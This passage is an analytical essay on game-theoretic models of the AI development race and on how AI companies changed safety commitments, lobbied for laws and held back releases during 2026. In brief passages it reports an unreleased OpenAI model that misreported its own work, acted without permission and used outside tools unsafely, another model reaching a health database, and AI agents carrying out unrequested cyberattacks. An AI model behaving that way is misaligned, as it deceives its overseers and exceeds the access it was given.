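Stafford and Trager model a race in which research succeeds at unpredictable times, knowledge accumulates, and accidents hurt everyone. They find that a leader can sometimes persuade a follower to give up the most dangerous line of research by sharing other discoveries. When the rewards for coming first are high, this works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. A follower that is far behind poses too little threat for the leader to want a deal.

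Regular payments from the leader to the follower often fail to prevent a race in cases where sharing technology succeeds. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it has no reason to keep paying, and the follower can foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the follower strong enough to start racing again, so the leader still has something to lose by cheating. A leader that hopes for a decisive advantage may not want to preserve this informal sanction against itself.

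### RAND's single and repeated games

RAND has published two recent models of the race between the United States and China. In the first, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates by spending less on reducing risk. The winner's payoff is A and the loser's is B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c.

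Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. A country that accelerates against a careful rival raises its own chance of winning from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × (100 − 20) = 16. If c is below 16, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If c is above 16, a country that expects its rival to be careful prefers to be careful too. The game is then a coordination game, in which each country wants to match the other and there is more than one stable outcome. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because both countries incur c as soon as one accelerates, and the other loses nothing more by joining in.

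If the loser kept 60 instead of 20, a cost of 8 would be enough to make restraint stable. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the costs and rewards the same way.

They also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI has the same chance of arriving in each. Let p be the chance that it does not arrive. Until it does, each country earns C a round if both are careful and D if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns F. If anyone breaks the agreement, both accelerate from then on. Restraint holds if

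c + [p/(1 − p)] × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

The left side is what a cheat loses, both the shared cost and the better returns from continued restraint. The right side is what it gains in the round when it cheats. It gets a better chance at the prize if AGI arrives in that round, and higher earnings for that round if AGI doesn't.

With the captains' 3, 1 and 5 as C, D and F, c set at 5 and the other numbers unchanged, the countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma if they chose only once. If the chance of AGI each round is 10%, a country that cheats loses 23 and gains 5.2, so restraint holds. At 50%, the loss falls to 7 and the gain rises to 10, so restraint fails. Even at 10%, a prize above about 990 would break the agreement.

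As in the captains' game, a nearer end weakens restraint even though nobody knows the date. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance constant, but acknowledge that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. If it does, the countries might keep an agreement for years and then find that keeping it is no longer in their interest. If they could foresee when that would happen, they would have the same reason to cheat early as players who know the last round.

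RAND's second model offers less hope that repetition will lead to cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the countries would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Repeated play may do so because an early gain can make a country stronger in every later round. Root finds conditions that could support cooperation only when he includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

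### The argument that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay published by a philosophy teacher in August 2026, disputes the common use of the prisoner's dilemma to explain why nobody can stop racing. The essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be very unstable, because each side would be tempted to race ahead. It also quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that building a superintelligence, unlike building a nuclear weapon, is the same act as "firing" it, so the loser has no chance to retaliate. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

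The essay's model has two sides that each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds, both get 0. If one builds, it either wins or ruins everyone by losing control of its AI. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, with the same risk of losing control. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing to the rival is worth -100 and ruin is worth -900.

| | Payoff if the chance of ruin is 5% | Payoff if the chance of ruin is 20% |
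|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side builds | 50 | −100 |
| Both sides build | −45 | −180 |
| Only the rival builds | −140 | −260 |

At 5%, each side does better by building no matter what its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a side whose rival has stopped does worse by building than by stopping, even though it would be certain to come first. A side that trusts its rival to stop will therefore stop too, but if the rival builds, building is still the better reply.

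Game theorists call this second game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. It has the same two stable outcomes as RAND's coordination game. Neither side would have a reason to break an agreement to stop, as long as each could be sure the other was keeping it.

One game turns into the other when the chance of ruin equals the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from ruin. Here that is 100/1,000, or 10%. The threshold is 50% if ruin is as bad as winning is good, and 1% if ruin is 99 times as bad. The essay points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more. By their own estimates, an agreement could be in each side's interest if they think ruin is at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

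Others have reached similar conclusions. Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the race a trust dilemma and argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, as supporters of racing assume, a race would also bring a serious risk of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view.

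Some readers of the essay questioned its estimate of the prize. One commented that the benefit of winning could match the harm of ruin for someone who wants their own values to shape the whole future, and that a leader might expect superintelligence to save them from ageing and death. If winning were worth 900 instead of 100, the chance of ruin would have to exceed 50% before restraint became stable. The prize for the person making the decision may therefore matter more than the prize for their country.

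### The reply that the rival will build it anyway

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) considers two players who are already racing and asks whether each would rather deploy first or let the other do it. A catastrophe harms both equally, whoever causes it. This harm therefore appears in both options and cancels out, so increasing it does not make either player hold back.

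Suppose two players can each deploy an AI that has an 80% chance of being safe. Deployment costs 10, a safe AI is worth 40 to whoever deploys first, and each player loses 200 in a catastrophe. The first to deploy can expect 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −18. The other gets nothing from a safe AI and can expect −0.2 × 200 = −40. Each would rather lose 18 than 40, so each tries to deploy first, although both would be better off if nobody did.

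Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 12.5 to 62.5. Below 12.5, the prize doesn't cover the cost of deploying, and above 62.5, the first player expects to gain despite the risk. If the loss from a catastrophe is 400 instead of 200, the region extends to 112.5, so a wider range of prizes leads the players to race towards an outcome that both expect to be bad.

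Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. In his model of the AI race, holding back gives no protection.

This result is consistent with RAND's first model and with the August essay. In both, a player whose rival is certain to race does better by racing too, no matter how bad the shared catastrophe would be. In Tan's model, unlike the others, the players can't choose an outcome in which neither deploys. He defends this by saying that he describes a race already under way, while Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before the race begins. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the racers could still stop together, which can't be worked out mathematically.

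The cancellation also depends on both players being equally careful. If a player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's only 70%, deploying first seems to reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 0.1 × 200 = 20. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would rush even if the prize were worthless. A greater fear of catastrophe makes this motive stronger. Each developer can believe its own AI is the safer one, though at most one of them is right.

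With the figures above, Tan's suicide region disappears if the player who comes second gets at least 44% of the value of a safe AI. A penalty that falls only on the player who deploys an unsafe system would also help, because it doesn't cancel out.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends Tan's payoffs to any number of developers and adds the cost of finding a partner, which makes direct cooperation unprofitable. It also treats cooperation as harmful when cooperating speeds up deployment and nobody pays for the added risk. For example, two developers who share research may help each other deploy sooner.

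### When one side might stop alone

In the August essay's model, nobody stops unless they trust their rival to stop. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that a state might sometimes pause even while its rival keeps racing. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and compare the harm of losing control with the value of a safe win.

For two equally strong states in a winner-take-all race with fairly little technological uncertainty, the model gives two thresholds for how bad losing control is relative to how good a safe win is. Below a ratio of 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser of a safe race kept 30% of the winner's payoff, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

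Unequal states can behave differently. Suppose the follower has only a 12% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then pauses whatever the follower does, because it is likely to win anyway and doesn't want to take the extra risk. The follower races whatever the leader does, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up, so an observer who watched only the leader would miss the danger.

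The claim that a state might pause alone depends on an unusual meaning of "pause". In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses while an equally strong rival races still has an 18% chance of getting superintelligence first, and if it wins, it does so safely. This is closer to slow, careful development than to a complete halt. If pausing meant giving up any chance of winning, a state in their model would never gain by pausing alone, because the rival would win and bring the same 15% risk.

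### Whether it helps to see what the rival is doing

Verification may help build the trust that a stag hunt requires, but it can also create new reasons not to stop. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes *Racing to Ruin*, a model by researchers at MIT and Columbia. In the model, two firms profit from AI while raising the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' income. Each firm is either rational, and might stop if the other did, or of a type that never stops.

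If the firms trust each other very little, they race until disaster strikes. If they trust each other a great deal, two rational firms will almost certainly stop. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster. The finding resembles the 1982 result about repeated games in which a small chance of meeting a committed reciprocator led selfish players to cooperate. Here, though, the suspicion that the other firm is committed to racing discourages cooperation.

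When firms learn quickly what their rivals are doing, each has more reason to stop first, because a rational rival will find out sooner and follow. But each firm also loses less by waiting for the other to stop, and if both wait, neither stops. Clark reports that greater transparency can at first eliminate an outcome in which firms with moderate trust stop early, and that this outcome returns only when detection becomes fast enough.

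Tan expects verification to calm the race early on but to set off a sprint near the end, when a follower that sees the leader about to win may release an unsafe system first. An inspection system that works well for years may therefore need a separate plan for the last few months. Stafford and Trager find that agreements to share technology can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

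### Which assumptions decide the answer

The August essay notes that how bad it is to lose to a rival doesn't affect whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But the worse losing is, the more a side must trust its rival before it should stop. With a 20% chance of ruin and the essay's payoffs given above, a side should stop only if it is at least 44% confident that its rival will stop too. The table changes one assumption at a time.

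| Assumption | Confidence needed that the rival will stop |
|---|---|
| Win 100, lose −100, ruin −900, 20% chance of ruin | 44% |
| Chance of ruin falls to 12% | 81% |
| Chance of ruin falls to 5% | No level is enough |
| Winning gains 200 and losing costs 200 | 89% |
| Losing costs 20 | 32% |
| Losing costs 500 | 71% |

Somebody who thinks losing to China or the United States would be almost as bad as extinction could therefore accept the essay's argument and still race, because they would hold back only if they were nearly sure the other side would too. Making defeat less terrible lowers the certainty they need, even when it doesn't change the type of game.

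The essay's game is played only once, so the table doesn't represent how far away the end is. In the longer models of Han and Abraham and their colleagues, restraint is easier when the end is distant. But a distant prize can make people less interested in negotiating, and they may begin only when the end is so close that an agreement is hard to keep.

All these calculations are less reassuring if the racers disagree about the risk. Suppose one side puts the chance of ruin at 20% and the other at 5%. The second side will build regardless of what its rival does. If the first side knows this, it will build too, even though it would have been content to stop. A scientific finding that AI is more dangerous than people thought would support restraint only if both sides believed it and each knew that the other did.

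## What AI developers have done as the stakes rose

Real developers have to deal with courts, customers, staff and governments, which most models of the race leave out. They also believe that the stakes have risen. The head of Anthropic, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The evidence from other groups suggests three predictions about how developers might respond:

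1. They turn to law and government, as some Shasta County landowners did when they moved up their ladder of responses.
2. They loosen or break the rules that were supposed to restrain them.
3. Restraint persists, and they keep giving up gains they could have taken.

All three can come true at once, since a developer might weaken its own rules because it doesn't trust its rivals, ask for a law that binds everyone, and hold back a dangerous product in the meantime.

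A few events cannot settle which prediction is right, especially since most of those below happened within three months and some probably caused others. Suppose each of five events is twice as likely if restraint is persisting as if it is failing. If the events are independent, together they multiply the odds that restraint is persisting by 32, but if one public scare caused all five, they multiply those odds by only about 2. News reports are also a skewed sample, because a company will announce a cancelled release but has good reason not to disclose a skipped test.

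### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shared its values if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

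The promise would take effect when OpenAI had the least to lose by breaking it. Suppose the winner takes a prize of 100 and OpenAI still has a 30% chance of winning. If OpenAI cared only about its own payoff, it would stop only for a share worth more than 30. The charter leaves any such share to later negotiation. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the other project was careful enough and close enough to success.

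The charter, including this promise, remained in place after OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, but in April 2026 OpenAI published new principles with no mention of stepping aside. The news site index.vn called this a complete reversal of the company's original position on competing with other labs. OpenAI may still consider itself bound, since omitting a promise is not the same as withdrawing it, but a competitor would be unwise to count on that.

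OpenAI still competes with Anthropic, another company that presents itself as safety-conscious. This does not prove that OpenAI has broken its promise, because people disagree about what counts as AGI and OpenAI may not think Anthropic is close enough to building it. The promise is so vague that outsiders would struggle to identify a breach.

### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Several developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they will test for and the protections they will put in place. An April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also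 promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after it appeared. Suppose OpenAI and a competitor both have safeguards that rate 10 on some scale. If the competitor drops to 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective. The promise about overall risk is meant to rule this out, but OpenAI judges for itself what counts as a meaningful increase in that risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document about its legal duties, still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of the company's approach, so the clause presumably still applies.

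Anthropic changed its rules more. In 2023 it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A revision in October 2024 made the testing rules more flexible but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company released a complete rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and that an executive had told *Time* it made little sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".

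Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

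Some of its promises concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. The last row of the table covers a case that the specific promises leave out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
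| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No specific duty to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing if that would make its models safer |

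One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise in the second row. If four competitors each have an independent 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all four are careful is only 66%, which is hardly strong evidence.

Anthropic used to promise to be careful whatever other developers did, and now in effect promises to be careful if they are. In a stag hunt, where each side would stop if it trusted the other to stop, a conditional promise can sustain restraint. But if every developer adopted the same policy, it would also be stable for all of them to be careless, because none would have the evidence of others' care that would require it to delay.

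The February rewrite is the clearest example of a developer loosening its rules, although Anthropic was changing its own rule and did so openly. It acted before the problem it feared had arisen, much as a player in a finite game defects early because he expects others to defect later. Anthropic may also have changed the rule because it had found that listing exact controls for future models was too rigid. Legal caution is another possible reason. GovAI notes that California, New York and the European Union have drawn on such frameworks in their AI laws. Companies may become warier of making ambitious promises if they think a regulator could enforce them.

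### The request for an antitrust waiver

A company that thinks it cannot safely hold back alone has a reason to want a law that holds everyone back. In June 2026 Amodei argued that the government should be able to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September he proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and their governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its competitors did.

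Antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors, and a joint decision to improve products more slowly could easily look like one of them, so Amodei wanted a waiver from the American government. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match the commitment on evaluators. But Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

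The two men may disagree less than it seems. A company can let evaluators in without asking its competitors, but a common limit on the speed of development requires an agreement with them. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages leading developers from cooperating on safety. It quotes one of these developers as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

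A waiver is an unusual request to the government because it would let the developers make rules among themselves. The request fits the prediction that developers turn to law, but it also suggests that Amodei thinks an agreement between competitors could still work.

Other explanations for the September appeals are less flattering. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its leader asked everyone to slow down. A general slowdown could help the front-runner keep its lead.

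That explanation works less well for Anthropic's competitors. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours on 12 September. Musk had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown. A company that is behind might support a slowdown in the hope that the leader would slow down more than it did, but all four companies also shared a political reason to support one. American elections were 51 days away, legislators wanted to act, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

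The endorsements required almost no sacrifice, so they are weak evidence of willingness to slow down. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) also reported that disagreement over a coordinated slowdown emerged within days. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, people would know that they had been seeking "regulatory capture" (rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain) or staging an election stunt.

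### Two lawsuits with opposite aims

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that this could harm paying subscribers. Stan explains that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, including Amodei's and Altman's remarks about the waiver.

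A pact to slow down could look to subscribers like a cartel restricting supply, because they would pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly. But the leaders may have written their posts independently, in reaction to the same essay. The subscribers would need to show that the companies had reached an agreement, and similar opinions do not prove one.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026).

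Outsiders brought both suits, so neither is an example of developers turning to law. The suits matter mainly because they make it riskier for developers to keep informal order. If a leader publicly agrees with a competitor about slowing down, or admits the danger, the statement may become evidence of collusion in the first case and recklessness in the second. Lawyers might reasonably advise leaders to say less, which would make it harder for competitors to work out one another's intentions. Antitrust law could also make informal sanctions dangerous, because a careless competitor might sue developers that jointly refused to deal with it.

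### The model OpenAI did not release

Sixteen days after Altman endorsed a slower pace, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company said the model fell short on safety. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, it was not always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead without permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

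Zeff calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. The case supports the prediction that restraint persists, since OpenAI gave up a more capable product while its competitors kept selling theirs. But an ordinary software company might also hold back a product that misleads customers about its work. Liability was also a concern. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* mentions that another OpenAI model had gained access to Australia's health system database. Publicity could also have mattered, because releasing the model so soon after Altman's endorsement would have looked bad.

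The decision is also weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave in a last round. A developer racing for a decisive advantage can use a model to build the next one without ever selling it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe internally as well, but the "extremely high bar" she described was for models it ships to users. OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable. *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports that one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Customers therefore waited weeks longer for a new model, but OpenAI stayed in the race.

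### Anthropic's speed limit

Anthropic later accepted delays that affected the race more directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined possible laws, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and announced that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

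Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is therefore willing to wait alone for a sixth to a quarter as long as it would if every developer had to. This gives a rough idea of how much restraint it thinks it can exercise without a law, though it might lengthen the wait later.

The six-week delay also falls within a limit Amodei set in September, when he wrote that American companies could safely slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese companies. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind in early December, so the delay would use less than half of that lead. Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with Roussel and colleagues' finding that a strong leader may pause alone, so we should hesitate to expect the same restraint from a developer that is behind.

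A delay can also have causes that outsiders cannot see, such as a shortage of computing power or a technical problem. Amodei writes that embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic, and they may be able to tell a deliberate delay from an unavoidable one. Anthropic had recently gone public, and Parekh reports that its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. If shareholders like caution, or expect the new rules to hold back competitors, slowing down may cost Anthropic less than it appears to.

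### The cryptographic findings

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) revealed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) describes a joint statement by the two companies as rare.

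This shows some restraint, since each company could have published first and taken the credit. But the government was closely involved. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two official notices on 2 December, one describing the discoveries as a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. The companies consulted officials about what to disclose and when. A Digg summary of a New York Times report, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (December 2026), describes more direct pressure from the National Security Agency, though the joint statement did not announce a pause.

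Anthropic and OpenAI also had their own reasons for secrecy. They hope to finish moving their systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, and anyone who learned the methods before then might have used them against the companies. Security researchers commonly give defenders time to fix a flaw before publishing it, so the companies could follow an existing custom.

Above all, keeping the findings secret did not slow either company's AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI kept the models that made the discoveries and the knowledge of how the models made them. The statement is therefore better evidence that two rivals can cooperate when a government brings them together than that either would give up its place in the race.

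### Staff who left in protest

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, September 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate, not a formal company reply, that the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10%, though he thought current models posed little risk. Amodei's first essay appeared days after an employee had quit over safety (Isaac, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, 2026). The resignation may have influenced its timing, but Amodei gave other reasons for writing it, including faster progress and a swarm of AI agents that had carried out cyberattacks nobody asked for.

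By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, Digital Market Reports, October 2026). The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra gives that reply some support. Robinson knew the company's safety work from the inside, but people who resign may also have personal grievances. Two departures from large companies are also weak evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

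A resignation can be an informal sanction, because it is a refusal to deal with the company. This sanction is easier to use if former staff can speak freely. Anthropic promises in its scaling policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. Employees who have left also have less to lose from angering the company, so they are more likely to give a warning but have less reason to be fair.

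Amodei describes a milder version of the same sanction in his November essay. When a candidate accepts a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few such conversations, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this and offers no figures, but it is plausible that losing candidates has this effect wherever developers compete for a small number of skilled people.

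Quitting may become a weaker sanction as more safety-minded employees use it. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged them to leave. If many followed his advice, the companies would have fewer employees who might object to a dangerous decision. Automation will also make departures less damaging to the companies. Part of Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model is that it could replace a developer's entire research staff. A developer with AI that could do this would have little to fear from researchers who threatened to leave.

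## What to add when informal order will not hold to the end

Any restraint on a developer or state seeking a decisive advantage has to take effect before that party wins, or leave somebody able to stop it afterwards. People designing such restraints can lower the temptation to cheat, raise the value of good standing, add a penalty or delay the end of the race.

### Sharing the prize

A company can pledge part of its future AI profits to its competitors, or competitors can swap shares now so that each owns part of the others. Both lower the temptation to cheat. Suppose, as before, that breaking a safety rule raises a racer's chance of winning a prize of 100 from 50% to 70%, but the added danger lowers the rule-breaker's expected payoff by 5. Breaking the rule stops being worthwhile once the loser is guaranteed at least 37.5 of the 100.

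A share swap is a little safer than a pledge because the eventual loser owns the shares before anybody wins. But a company beyond the reach of the law could ignore its shareholders as easily as its pledges.

Part of the prize, such as military supremacy, cannot be divided. Hobbes recommends in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, that people use such things in common if they can, and otherwise draw lots or take turns. But drawing lots for military supremacy would leave the loser at the winner's mercy, and taking turns would depend on the first holder giving it up.

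A joint project comes closest to common use, but it ends the race only if the members stop working separately. Suppose two members each expect 50 from the project, and a secret rival project would give one of them a 20% chance of taking the whole 100 and otherwise leave it with its 50. Cheating is then worth 60 if it goes undetected. If a member caught cheating is expelled with nothing, its partner needs at least a one in six chance of catching it to remove the gain from cheating. Members would therefore have to inspect one another's computers, and they might still fight over who runs the project.

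### Taking smaller steps

Splitting a deal into smaller steps lowers the gain from cheating at each step without changing the total. Suppose two captains share a store of whale oil, and one of them could gain 47 by stealing all of it. At d = 0.9 his future whaling is worth 18, so he takes the oil. If the captains sell it in ten lots and stop at the first theft, he can gain only 4.7 at a time and does better to stay honest.

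The captains must notice a theft quickly, because a thief who can take four lots before anybody finds out gains 18.8. They must also expect to go on whaling together after the tenth lot. If they don't, a thief loses nothing by stealing that lot, and the captains can reason backwards from it to the earlier lots.

AI developers could agree on a limit to the computing power used to train a model, and raise it in small steps, inspecting one another before each increase. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand small steps anyway, at different speeds in different fields, with no single moment that lets one country take control. If he is right, the race already has much of the protection that agreed small steps would give it.

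Small steps in computing power might still produce a large jump in ability. David Abecassis points out in *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. A model's abilities can also grow considerably after the main training. He also warns of salami slicing, in which a cheat goes only slightly too far each time and never gives the others a clear reason to respond. The steps must be small enough to limit the temptation to cheat but distinct enough for others to see when somebody takes one too many.

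### Posting a bond

A bond, like the ones that could keep departing merchants honest, adds a penalty that doesn't depend on future dealings. In the race for a prize of 100, breaking the rule raises expected winnings by 20, so the certain loss of a bond of 20 is enough to deter it. But a winner who is beyond punishment might take its bond back. A cheat would then lose the bond only if it lost the race, which happens 30% of the time, so the bond would have to be about 67 to deter cheating. For a prize of 1,000 it would have to be about 667, and few racers could put up that much.

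Money is also a poor bond for a company that expects AI to make it immensely rich. A better bond would be something the company needs during the race. For example, it could place some of its computers in a neutral country that would switch them off if the company broke the rules. Losing them would punish the company and reduce its chance of winning. The neutral country would have to resist bribes and threats from both sides, and the arrangement would fail if the company had enough computers elsewhere to win anyway.

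### National law with penalties

Hobbes argues that covenants need a coercive power that can threaten punishment "greater than the benefit they expect by the breach". A legal penalty adds to informal sanctions, but a fine cannot take more than a company has. If a company worth 50 could gain 60 by breaking the law, no fine would deter it. Officials would need the power to stop a project under way, or to imprison the people who ordered it.

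That requires officials who know what is happening inside the company, and a government that would rather stop the company than see it win. A law can also hasten what it is meant to prevent, because a developer that knows when a ban will start has reason to finish before then. And a national law does not directly restrain rivals abroad, so a government may hesitate to pass it.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026). He did promise a cyber security bill with tougher fines and a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That bill would cover data centres, but its purpose is to protect computer systems from attack, not to stop a developer that builds a dangerous model.

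### Inspection and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
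- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered developers the institute's help with independent evaluation and offered other countries its expertise.

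The reporting and the outside checks would make cheating easier to detect, which could deter some of it even without new penalties. Suppose a captain's good standing is worth 18 to him and he loses it if he is caught stealing. His expected loss from stealing is 5.4 if the others have a 30% chance of catching him, and 16.2 if they have a 90% chance. Raising the chance from 30% to 90% would therefore deter a theft worth 10 but not one worth 20.

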